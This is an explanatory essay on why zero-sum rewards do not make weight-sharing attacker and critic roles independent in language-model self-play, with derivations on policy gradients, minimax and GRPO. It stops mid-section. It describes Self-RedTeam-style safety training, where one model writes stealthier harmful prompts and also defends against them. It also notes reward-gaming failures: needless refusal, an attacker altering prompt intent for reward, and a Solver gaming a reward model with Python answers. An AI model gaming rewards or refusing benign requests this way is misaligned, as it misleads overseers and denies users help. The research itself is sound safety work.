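# Why zero-sum rewards do not make weight-sharing roles independent

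## One network in two opposed roles

Self-play trains a machine-learning system by having it compete against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and credits it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. In Go the two sides do the same job, but researchers who apply self-play to large language models often give them different jobs. The side in the generator role produces answers, and the side in the critic role is rewarded for exposing failures in those answers.

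Both roles can run on a single network. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a typical language model, and together they determine how the network responds to any input. Under weight sharing the two roles use the same weights, and only the input differs. A prompt tells the network which part it is playing, a device known as role conditioning. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, set this out cleanly for a word game, Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and has to lead a defender into saying it unawares, while the defender has to guess the word first. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ produces text $y$ after input $x$, the two players are

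$$\mu_\theta(u \mid s) = \pi_\theta(u \mid f_{\text{attack}}(s)), \qquad \nu_\theta(v \mid s') = \pi_\theta(v \mid f_{\text{defend}}(s')),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the conversation so far and $f_{\text{attack}}$ and $f_{\text{defend}}$ are two prompt templates wrapped around it. There are two templates and one $\theta$. The players can still behave very differently, since a language model's output depends heavily on its prompt.

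The two roles receive zero-sum rewards, meaning that one gains exactly what the other loses, so $R_A = -R_D$ in every round. An external judge decides who won. The judge can be a rule, a program or another model, as long as it does not train along with the two roles. In Adversarial Taboo, it is a simple text check for whether the secret word appears in the defender's utterances.

For open-ended tasks, the judge is usually a reward model, a network that scores answers, and researchers tend to modify the zero-sum rule. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had one model write instructions as "Challenger" and follow them as "Solver". The Solver received the reward model's score, and the Challenger received the negative of the Solver's average score on its instruction. In some experiments, the play degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver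 began answering most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues then added a quality score to both players' rewards, which fixed the problem but made the game no longer zero-sum.

### How one set of weights learns from two rewards

Training of this kind is reinforcement learning: the network produces outputs, receives rewards, and changes so that well-rewarded outputs become more probable. The usual tool is the policy gradient. For role $P$, with input $x_P$, output $y_P$ and reward $R_P$, it is

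$$g_P = \mathbb{E}\big[(R_P - b_P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_P \mid x_P, P)\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the output just produced more likely. The number in front sets how far to move and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline $b_P$ is the reward this role usually gets. An output becomes more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many rounds.

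With separate networks, each role would apply its own $g_P$ to its own weights. Here both roles share the weights $\theta$, so the training program adds $g_A$ and $g_D$ and takes a single step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g_A + g_D)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

Opposite rewards generally don't make the two terms cancel, because the rewards attach to different outputs. If the attacker wins a round, the step makes the attacker's text more likely given the attacker's input and the defender's reply less likely given the defender's input, and those are different changes to the weights. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that exact cancellation does occur in one special design, where the same output receives a score in both roles within a single normalisation group.

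In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained single models to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. They kept a separate baseline for each role in each game, because the first player in tic-tac-toe, for example, has an advantage, and one common baseline would misjudge both sides. Without separate baselines, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and their reasoning traces became increasingly empty.

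### A round of Self-RedTeam

Much of the direct evidence on opposed roles in one network comes from safety training. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, a system in which one language model both writes the attacks and answers them.

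Each round begins with a seed prompt from an existing collection. Half the seeds ask for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The other half look similar but are innocent, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The model, prompted to act as an attacker, then rewrites the seed. It should make harmful seeds stealthier and innocent ones suspicious-looking, without changing whether they are harmful. The innocent seeds are needed because a defender that received only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything.

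Next, the same model receives the rewritten prompt with a defender's instruction and answers it. Each role reasons privately before it writes, and the other role sees only the finished text. Although their reasoning is private, both roles use the same weights.

The judge, which is the classifier WildGuard-7B in the main experiments, then labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels determine two rewards for the defender. The first is $h$ for a harmless answer and $-h$ for a harmful one. The second is $r$ for refusing a harmful prompt or complying with a harmless one, and $-r$ for the wrong choice. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards.

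| What the judge finds | Defender receives | Attacker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal | $+h + r$ | $-h - r$ |
| Harmful prompt, harmless answer without a refusal | $+h - r$ | $-h + r$ |
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | $-h - r$ | $+h + r$ |
| Innocent prompt, harmless answer | $+h + r$ | $-h - r$ |
| Innocent prompt, refusal | $+h - r$ | $-h + r$ |

The attacker does better when the defender either gives a harmful answer or refuses needlessly. Two other reward terms are not part of the zero-sum reward. Both roles get a small reward for keeping to the required format, and the attacker gets one for preserving the seed's intent. Without the intent reward, the attacker could turn a harmful request into an innocent one and be rewarded when the defender refused. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as soft constraints on how the roles may play, and regard the underlying game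 as zero-sum.

Finally, the training program gathers a batch of rounds, computes both roles' rewards, and updates the single set of weights using attacker and defender samples together. It rescales each role's learning signal separately to a mean of zero and a common spread, which Liu and colleagues found critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

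Only half the seeds go through the attacker. The rest go to the defender as written, so the defender contributes about two training samples for every one from the attacker, and its average reward includes prompts the attacker never modified. Because of this difference and the added format and intent terms, the numbers that multiply the two gradients are not exact opposites, even though the rewards in the table are.

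The procedure does make models safer. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the adversarial harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, down from 74.2%.

### Attackers and critics

The defender has the generator role, since the judge scores its answers, and the attacker has the critic role, since it is rewarded when those answers fail. The fit is imperfect, mostly because an attacker writes before the answer exists and has to anticipate which input will bring out a fault, while a critic only has to recognise a fault in a finished answer. An attacker also doesn't have to explain what went wrong. It could stumble on a prompt that works and leave the judge to identify the fault.

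*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a critic in the ordinary sense. Its detector reads a source document and a finished claim, and marks the parts of the claim that the document does not support. Its generator writes unsupported claims on purpose and gets a higher reward the less often the detector catches them, but no reward if the detector never does. Projects also differ in which role the developers keep after training. Self-RedTeam is meant to produce a better defender. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) describes one shared vision-language model that is trained under several role prompts and then used with the verifier's prompt to judge whether captions fit their images.

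Results about attackers may not fully carry over to critics, because finding an input that triggers a failure is a different skill from spotting the failure in a finished text. A network might be good at one and poor at the other.

### Why developers share weights

The simplest reason to use one network for both roles is that a second large model takes up memory. Kuba and colleagues add that training against a separate adversary is notoriously unstable. Self-RedTeam needs no more GPU memory than training the defender alone on fixed attacks, though it takes roughly 44 to 48% more time because the model has to write the attacks during training.

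Sharing weights also gives each role an opponent of matching strength. A fixed opponent soon becomes too easy to beat, and a model learns little from a much stronger one that wins every round. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that when one network plays both sides, any improvement in one role means a stronger opponent for the other. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), on training language models for social games, likewise calls this an automatic curriculum.

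In Self-RedTeam, an attacker trained against a fixed defender put 86.3% of its attacks into a single tactic, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. This suggests that attacks become more varied when the defender also learns, but the comparison does not test whether that defender has to share the attacker's weights.

Some skills also carry over between roles. Cheng and colleagues note that both players in Adversarial Taboo need to know a lot about the secret word and to reason about what the other's remarks imply, so practice in one role should help in the other. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) criticize weight sharing but grant that it improves stability and performance.

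Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that an attacker and a defender should not share one model, though they think sharing is sensible when a teacher sets problems for a student. They say shared parameters can entangle the two objectives, let gradients from one role affect the other and make the attacks less aggressive, so they train two models. They also drop the zero-sum reward because, they argue, an attacker can do well under it by confusing the defender into producing gibberish. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports another design with separate models, in which one attacker trains alongside a varied collection of defenders.

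### Three meanings of "independent"

The argument for opposed rewards is that a critic role rewarded for every fault it exposes should search for faults as an unrelated critic would, with no reason to spare the generator role. Liu and colleagues formalize this using the Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They prove that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at such an equilibrium.

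The proof that the defender answers every prompt safely at equilibrium is by contradiction. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one. Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium. An attacker could then hold the defender to −1 by sending only that prompt. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender is already scoring −1. But the defender could score zero or more by refusing every prompt, so it would gain by switching, and this can't be an equilibrium.

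Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. The argument also requires that each step change one player's strategy while leaving the other's exactly as it was. Two separate players can meet this condition, but the zero-sum reward doesn't establish that two roles in one network can, because it determines only what each role receives after a round. "Independent" can mean at least three things here, and a system may have one kind of independence without the others.

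Free choice of strategy means that any way of attacking can be combined with any way of defending. In a shared network, a single setting of the weights fixes both, so La Malfa and colleagues observe that the attacker cannot adapt without altering the defender. They leave the role instructions out of their notation and write the two roles as the same policy. This makes the roles look more closely tied than they are, because the same weights can produce very different behaviour under the two instructions. It is hard to say how many combinations of attack and defence a large network can reach.

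Another form of independence is separate learning, which means that a training step for one role leaves the other role unchanged. Using different weights for each role guarantees this. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) describes an attacker and a defender that each have their own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a large frozen network. Since the adapters share no weights, neither role's update can directly disturb the other's. When the roles do share weights, a step for one may help the other, hurt it or do very little.

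The last is separate errors, where the critic role's blind spots differ from the generator role's. This is most of what people want from an outside reviewer, but separate weights alone do not provide it. The detector and generator in Yang and colleagues' system train in turn, with one frozen while the other learns, but both started from the same base model and may have inherited the same gaps. Suppose a model has never learned that two common medicines are dangerous together. As generator it might recommend the pair, and as critic it would have no particular reason to ask about them. A well-informed judge would catch the mistake if it came up, but the judge sees only the rounds the two roles play.

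## What sharing weights does to a zero-sum game

The mathematical case for opposed rewards goes back to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. One player picks $x$ from a set $X$ and tries to make a quantity $f(x,y)$ small. The other picks $y$ from a set $Y$ and tries to make it large. The theorem gives conditions under which

$$\min_{x\in X}\max_{y\in Y} f(x,y)=\max_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X} f(x,y).$$

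The minimiser commits first on the left-hand side and the maximiser replies, while the order is reversed on the right-hand side. Since the two sides are equal, neither player is worse off for committing first. There is then a saddle point, which in a zero-sum game is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

*Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) lists the conditions for the guarantee. The function must be continuous, convex in $x$ and concave in $y$; the sets must be convex; and the constraints must be uncoupled, meaning the maximiser may choose from the whole of $Y$ whatever $x$ the minimiser has picked. If the players choose probabilities over a finite list of moves, the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and the sets are convex, which satisfies the conditions on the function and the sets. This covers language models too, since their texts have a maximum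 length and so form a finite list. But randomising does not uncouple the constraints. Two players in separate rooms have uncoupled choices, but whether two roles in one network do depends on the network.

Each setting of the weights $\theta$ produces one attacking strategy $\mu_\theta$ and one defending strategy $\nu_\theta$, and the only pairs available to training are those that some single setting produces. Fix an attacking strategy $\mu$, and the defences still on offer are

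$$Z(\mu)=\{\nu_\theta : \mu_\theta=\mu\}.$$

If $Z(\mu)$ contains every defence for every $\mu$, the premise holds and sharing weights has caused no problem so far. If it contains only some of them, the minimax theorem no longer applies.

### When one choice limits the other

Goktas and Greenwald studied coupled choices in economics in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021). Their example is a Fisher market, where buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods and prices determine which bundles each buyer can afford. The general problem is $\min_{x\in X}\max_{y\in Z(x)} f(x,y)$, where $x$ determines the set $Z(x)$ from which $y$ is chosen. Even the existence of a solution requires an extra condition, that $Z(x)$ changes continuously with $x$.

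For problems like this the minimax theorem can fail, as *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) points out. One of its examples is small enough to solve by hand:

$$\min_{x\in[-1,1]}\;\max_{\substack{y\in[-1,1]\\ x+y\le 1}}\; x^2+y+1.$$

Without the constraint $x+y\le 1$, the minimiser plays $x=0$, the maximiser plays $y=1$, and the value is 2 in either order. With the constraint, a minimiser who moves first can do better by playing $x=\tfrac12$. This adds $\tfrac14$ but limits the maximiser to $y\le\tfrac12$, so the value falls to 1.75. If the maximiser moves first, it plays $y=1$ and the value is 2 again. Moving first is now an advantage, which can't happen when the choices are independent. The minimiser gains by taking options away from its opponent, even though $x=\tfrac12$ is a poor reply to any $y$.

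Similarly, a weight setting in a shared network can keep the defender's score high by making the attacker weak. However, the two papers treat their problems as Stackelberg games, in which one player commits and the other then solves a restricted problem. Self-play has no such order of moves, because both strategies change together when the training program changes $\theta$. So the work on coupled constraints shows why the minimax guarantee can fail, but not where self-play ends up.

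### One coin for two players

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which to see this. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the evader if the coins agree, and the evader wins a point from the matcher if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability $a$ and the evader with probability $b$, the matcher's average gain per round is

$$u(a,b)=(2a-1)(2b-1),$$

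and the evader's is $-u(a,b)$. The only equilibrium is $a=b=\tfrac12$, where both average zero.

If one network plays both parts with no input indicating which part it is playing, it has a single probability of heads, $p$. Then $a=b=p$, and the matcher gets $(2p-1)^2$ on average. This is never negative because the evader needs the coins to differ, and two flips of the same coin agree at least half the time.

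The matcher's own-role gradient is the derivative of its gain with respect to $a$, with $b$ held fixed, and equals $2(2b-1)$. The evader's own-role gradient is the derivative of its gain with respect to $b$, with $a$ held fixed, and equals $-2(2a-1)$. At $a=b=p$, the two gradients are $2(2p-1)$ and $-2(2p-1)$. Training adds them, and the sum is zero for every $p$.

| $p$ | Matcher's gain | Evader's gain | Evader's gain if it always showed tails | Matcher's gradient | Evader's gradient | Sum |
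|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

At $p=0.9$ the evader loses 0.64 per round and could win 0.8 by always showing tails. Its gradient points towards tails, but the matcher's points just as strongly towards heads, so the network does not change. Game theorists measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best reply. Here the evader could gain 1.44 and the matcher 0.16, so the exploitability is 1.6, and the summed update does not reduce it.

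The update is zero only on average over many rounds. In a single round where the coins differ, it moves $p$ towards tails if the matcher showed heads and the evader tails, and towards heads in the reverse case. Both cases are equally likely, so $p$ wanders with no tendency to approach one half.

*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) describes updating a shared policy as picking one agent at random and improving that agent's reward while the others keep playing the current policy. In the coin game, this is like choosing a probability of heads before learning whether you will be matcher or evader. Against an opponent who shows heads 90% of the time, a matcher should show heads and an evader should show tails. But if you are equally likely to be either, every choice has an expected reward of zero.

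In matching pennies, a shared policy can represent the equilibrium at $p=\tfrac12$, but training doesn't move it in that direction. In other games, a shared policy can't represent the best pair of policies at all. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for the XOR game, in which two cooperating agents score only when they choose different actions. Two separate policies can learn the optimum. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the game to an even number $n$ of agents, who score only when one specified half choose 0 and the rest choose 1, or the reverse. The best shared policy tosses a fair coin for every agent and earns $2/2^n$ of the possible reward, which is half for two agents, an eighth for four and about 0.2% for ten. All these agents have the same goal, so the loss comes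 only from sharing weights.

### Total gradients and own-role gradients

Zero-sum training in one network does not always cancel itself out. The roles' rewards add up to zero, so the network's total reward cannot change. The updates would therefore cancel under one kind of gradient, but training uses a different kind.

Write $J_A(\alpha,\beta)$ for the attacker's average reward when the attacker runs on weights $\alpha$ and the defender on weights $\beta$. The defender's average reward is $J_D=-J_A$. Sharing sets $\alpha=\beta=\theta$. If $\theta$ changes, the attacker's reward changes through both players' behaviour, and its total gradient is

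$$\nabla_\theta J_A(\theta,\theta)=\partial_\alpha J_A+\partial_\beta J_A .$$

The defender's total gradient is the negative of this, so the two always cancel, for any zero-sum game and any network. The own-role gradients leave out the effect that passes through the opponent. They are $g_A=\partial_\alpha J_A$ and $g_D=\partial_\beta J_D=-\partial_\beta J_A$, so

$$g_A+g_D=\partial_\alpha J_A-\partial_\beta J_A .$$

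This is zero only where the two partial derivatives happen to be equal.

The policy gradient produces own-role gradients because it treats the reward as a number and multiplies it by the gradient for the text that a role wrote. The attacker's total gradient would also include the gradient for the defender's reply multiplied by the attacker's reward, which would train the defender to lose. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) explicitly writes out the self-play case, with one set of weights but a separate gradient for each player that runs through that player's own actions.

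The two roles' gradients cancel in matching pennies because swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves $u(a,b)$ unchanged, which makes the two partial derivatives equal whenever $a=b$. In rock-paper-scissors, swapping the two strategies reverses the sign of the payoff. If one policy plays both sides, its average reward is zero whatever it does, so each side's total gradient is also zero, but the own-role gradients are identical and reinforce each other. Against a policy that plays too much rock, both sides do better with more paper, so the summed update increases paper. The same holds for any game in which both players have the same job, which helps explain why self-play can work in such games even if the network never learns which player it is. Attack and defence are different jobs, so this symmetry does not prevent their gradients from cancelling.

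The difference between the two gradients also matters for reading published objectives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, train one language model as attacker and defender. A judge gives each answer a score from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), which their program converts into an attack reward $r^{\text{att}}$ and a defence reward $r^{\text{def}}$ that add up to 1. They then present a single objective for the shared weights, the average of $\lambda r^{\text{att}}+r^{\text{def}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the attack counts. Since $r^{\text{att}}=1-r^{\text{def}}$, that expression equals

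$$\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,r^{\text{def}} .$$

Taken literally, the shared model's objective is the sum of both roles' rewards, with the attacker's reward multiplied by $\lambda$. When $\lambda=1$, this sum is constant, so there is nothing to maximise. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the model could score better by writing weak attacks, and when $\lambda$ is above 1, by giving in to attacks.

The results don't look like any of these. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of one established automated attack fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. The same training method also produced an attacker that succeeded against another model, Qwen3-8B, on 84.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, slightly above the 83.0% of the best specialised attacker in the comparison. A model can become good at both roles if the text it writes in each role is trained on that role's own reward. It is hard to see how gradient ascent on the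 literal sum of the two rewards could produce the same result.

### One answer scored in both roles

There is nonetheless a way to set up training so that own-role gradients cancel completely, and it involves a very common algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the model produce several outputs for the same input and judges each by comparison with the rest. In the form that *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) sets out, output $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage

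$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R+\varepsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $s_R$ its standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage then multiplies the gradient of that output's log-probability. Suppose a model answers a question four times and only one answer is right, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

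These advantages add up to zero, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the zero-sum property. It holds for every GRPO group, including those with no opponent. It does not make the update zero, because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different output. The update is zero when all outputs in a group get the same reward, so the model learns only from inputs on which its reward varies.

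Nie, Luo and colleagues apply GRPO to a zero-sum game in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. Their model reads a table of payoffs and writes strategies for the row and column players in a single answer. One could train it by self-play, scoring each answer once as each player, with opposite rewards. They prove that the model learns nothing about strategy if both scores enter the same group.

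The proof takes a few lines. Let the model write $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$, where answer $y_k$ gets $r_k$ as row player and $-r_k$ as column player. The group then contains $2G$ rewards, and each $r_k$ has its negative beside it, so the average is exactly zero. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac1G\textstyle\sum_k r_k^2}.$$

If $\sigma=0$, all rewards are zero and so are all advantages. Otherwise answer $y_k$ has the advantages $r_k/\sigma$ and $-r_k/\sigma$. Both multiply the gradient of the same text, so its contribution to the update is

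$$\Big(\frac{r_k}{\sigma}-\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)=0 .$$

Every answer contributes zero, so the whole strategic gradient is zero. The cancellation is exact in every batch here, whereas with the shared coin it held only on average.

Nie and colleagues note that their result leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty can still move the weights, but it carries no information about how to play. The result also does not apply to self-play with separate copies of the policy, or to groups that treat the roles asymmetrically. It does not cover Self-RedTeam either, because its attacker and defender write different texts in response to different prompts.

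Merging the groups is only part of the problem. If the program put the row scores in one group and the column scores in another, but still gave both scores to the same text, the row advantage would be $(r_k-\bar r)/s$ and the column advantage $-(r_k-\bar r)/s$, so they would still cancel. To avoid this, the two rewards must multiply different gradients. That happens when the roles write different texts, or when they write under different prompts, because then even identical words have different gradients.

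Nie and colleagues dropped opposed rewards in their own experiments. They scored each answer by how close its two strategies were to equilibrium and gave the model one reward for the pair. After training on small games, the model solved 37% of unseen five-by-five games on average, up from 2%, though the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. A model trained directly on solved examples solved 61%.

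### Telling the network its role

The simplest way to fix the shared coin is to tell the network which player it is, which multi-agent researchers call agent indication. If the network receives one input as matcher and another as evader, and can respond to them differently, it has two probabilities instead of one. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a single policy can reproduce any collection of separate policies once every observation is tagged with the agent's identity. This works because no two agents share a tagged input, so one can define the policy as agent 1's strategy on agent 1's inputs, agent 2's on agent 2's, and so on.

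Tagging the input with the role allows the two roles' strategies to be chosen independently, as the minimax theorem assumes, provided that the network is flexible enough to represent a different strategy for each role. No real network can represent every strategy, but neither can a separate network of the same size. To match two separate networks, a shared network needs to be at most about twice as large as one of them, because it can contain both and use the role input to select which one's output to use.

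This weakens La Malfa and colleagues' objection that the attacker cannot adapt without altering the defender. The equilibrium proof for Self-RedTeam requires that the defender could switch to refusing everything while the attacker stays the same, and a large role-conditioned model very probably has a weight setting that does this. So considering only which attacker-defender pairs are reachable doesn't show whether the objection is right.

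In some games, one network may be the natural choice for both sides. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) studies a game in which an attacker repeatedly splits its pieces into two sets and a defender destroys one of them. The defender's best strategy is to destroy the set with the higher potential, a measure of how dangerous its pieces are. The best attacker uses the same comparison to decide where to split. A single network that learns this comparison can therefore play both sides, and both will play optimally if the comparison is right.

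Prajapat and colleagues report something similar for a simulated soccer game. They gave one network each player's view of the field in turn, with that player's own position listed first. Agents trained this way slightly outperformed agents trained with two networks. They suggest this is because self-play uses the symmetry between the players. But both players have the same job in soccer, so the result is only weak evidence about attack and defence.

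Separate strategies don't guarantee an equilibrium either. In matching pennies with two independent coins, let $m=2a-1$ and $e=2b-1$ measure how far each player leans towards heads. The matcher's gain is $me$, and simultaneous gradient steps of size $s$ give

$$m\leftarrow m+s\,e,\qquad e\leftarrow e-s\,m .$$

Squaring and adding shows that $m^2+e^2$ grows by a factor of $1+s^2$ at each step, until the probabilities hit their limits. The players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. Prajapat and colleagues observed this divergence in experiments with matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, and addressed it with an update in which each player allows for the other's simultaneous move. Under plain gradient steps, the tied coin keeps whatever bias it has and the two free coins spiral outwards, so neither arrangement settles at one half.

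Even when a network can produce every pair of probabilities, a gradient step for one player can also move the other. Consider a network with two weights, $c$ and $d$, that shows heads with probability $\sigma(c)$ as matcher and $\sigma(c+d)$ as evader, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. It can produce any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because $c$ can set the matcher's and $d$ can then set the evader's. Suppose both start at 0.9, with $d=0$. The matcher's own-role gradient with respect to $(c,d)$ is $(0.144,\,0)$ and the evader's is $(-0.144,\,-0.144)$, so they sum to $(0,\,-0.144)$. The evader starts to move towards tails, so the role input has broken the deadlock. But the matcher doesn't move, although its own gradient points towards heads and a separate matcher would have followed it. The cross-role term, which is the inner product of the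 two gradients, is negative here.

### A baseline for each role

Role conditioning gives each player its own strategy, but the learning signal can still be poor. Suppose the first player wins 70% of rounds and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.4, while the second player averages −0.4. A baseline shared by both players would be zero because their rewards cancel in each round, so most of the first player's outputs would count as good and most of the second player's as bad.

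The separate baselines that Liu and colleagues use in *SPIRAL* are running averages of the reward, one for each game $G$ and role $p$, which the program subtracts from each new reward:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. In the example, a win by the favoured first player now counts for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. For the second player a win counts for 1.4 and a loss for −0.6, so the rarer and more informative results get more weight.

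Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average. Over all possible outputs, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$, so any constant multiplied by this term averages out. The average update for a shared coin with no role input is therefore still zero after the subtraction.

Reducing the noise made a large difference. In the run without role baselines, the model stopped reasoning, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. In the run with them, the reasoning stayed around 1,300 to 1,500 characters long, and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The run without role baselines used no baseline at all, but this differs little from using one shared baseline, because in a zero-sum game a baseline averaged equally over both roles is zero.

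Programs that use GRPO can get the same effect by grouping each role's outputs separately. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains one set of weights as both a Questioner and a Solver for reasoning about video. The Questioner makes four proposals for each instance, and the Solver answers each question eight times. The program compares each output only with others from the same role.

Per-role baselines stop helping once one side always wins, because the baseline then equals the reward, every advantage is zero, and learning stops. *Breaking the Impasse* found this in free-conversation games such as negotiation. The model learned the rules and its games grew longer, but results became predictable and its win rate against a fixed outside opponent fell. The paper proposes keeping a fast and a slow running average for each role. When the two averages agree and nearly all matches end the same way, the program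 compares the usual outcome with a high baseline and rare outcomes with a low one, which encourages the model to try something else. With Qwen3-4B, this method's average win rate in the negotiation game was 32.4%, compared with 16.8% for *SPIRAL*'s method.

This baseline depends on how the match ended, unlike an ordinary one, so it changes the average gradient. The two roles' adjusted rewards are also no longer exact opposites. Two separate networks could reach the same standstill, so weight sharing itself does not cause the problem.

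### Playing against a frozen copy

To find a best reply, a player needs an opponent whose strategy stays fixed. For Adversarial Taboo, Cheng and colleagues provide one by copying the model. The copy, with weights $\bar\theta$, plays a large batch of games against itself, and they then train the live model on those games. The attacker's objective is to raise its average reward against a defender fixed at $\nu_{\bar\theta}$, and the defender has a corresponding objective.

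As the live attacker changes, the recorded games no longer show how it would play. The program corrects for this by weighting each utterance by

$$\frac{\mu_\theta(u\mid s)}{\mu_{\bar\theta}(u\mid s)},$$

the probability that the live attacker would now produce it, divided by the probability that the copy gave it. A penalty keeps the live model close to the copy, because these weights become unreliable when the two differ a lot. Then the program makes a fresh copy and starts again. Cheng and colleagues ran three such rounds.

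Freezing the opponent does not change the direction of the first update after copying, because the policy gradient already leaves out any effect that passes through the opponent, and the live model and the copy are still identical. Freezing helps over the many steps that follow, when the attacker can keep improving against one target. *Tempo-Zero* does this on a smaller scale by holding the shared weights fixed while the Questioner writes, the Solver answers and the judge assigns rewards, so a question's reward always reflects the Solver as it was when the question was written.

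Freezing a copy of the opponent does not help a shared coin that has no role input. Against a copy that shows heads 90% of the time, the matcher's gradient is 1.6 and the evader's is −1.6, and the two cancel because both apply to the live coin. In a role-conditioned model, a frozen copy gives each role a steady opponent, but the live opponent can still change. In the network with weights $c$ and $d$, suppose the matcher trains alone against a frozen evader and raises its probability of heads from 0.9 to 0.95 by increasing $c$. The live evader also uses $c$, so with $d$ still at zero, it now shows heads 95% of the time too, without any training. The improved matcher wins 0.72 per round against the frozen evader and will win 0.81 once the program makes its next copy. The extra 0.09 comes entirely from the change that the matcher's training made to the evader.

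## How an update for one role changes the other

For small training steps, one can calculate how much one role's update changes the other. Let $V(\gamma,\kappa)$ be the generator role's average reward when the generator runs on weights $\gamma$ and the critic on weights $\kappa$. The critic receives $-V$, so the own-role gradients are

$$g=\partial_\gamma V,\qquad c=-\partial_\kappa V,$$

with both derivatives at the shared weights, $\gamma=\kappa=\theta$. A joint step of size $s$ moves the shared weights by $\Delta=s(g+c)$. If the step is small, any smooth quantity changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step, with an error of order $s^2$. So the generator's gain against the old critic, the critic's gain against the old generator, and the change in the in-game score once both have moved are

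$$\begin{aligned}
V(\theta+\Delta,\theta)-V(\theta,\theta)&\approx g\cdot\Delta=s\,(|g|^2+g\cdot c),\\
V(\theta,\theta)-V(\theta,\theta+\Delta)&\approx c\cdot\Delta=s\,(|c|^2+g\cdot c),\\
V(\theta+\Delta,\theta+\Delta)-V(\theta,\theta)&\approx (g-c)\cdot\Delta=s\,(|g|^2-|c|^2).
\end{aligned}$$

With separate weights, the generator would move by $sg$ and the critic by $sc$. Their gains against old opponents would be $s|g|^2$ and $s|c|^2$, and the in-game score would still change by $s(|g|^2-|c|^2)$. Sharing weights therefore adds the cross-role term $g\cdot c$ at first order. This term adds equally to both players' gains, so it cancels in the in-game score. Updates to players with separate weights interact only at second order, through the bilinear term that Prajapat and colleagues include in their update rule.

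Here are some cases with $g=(1,0)$:

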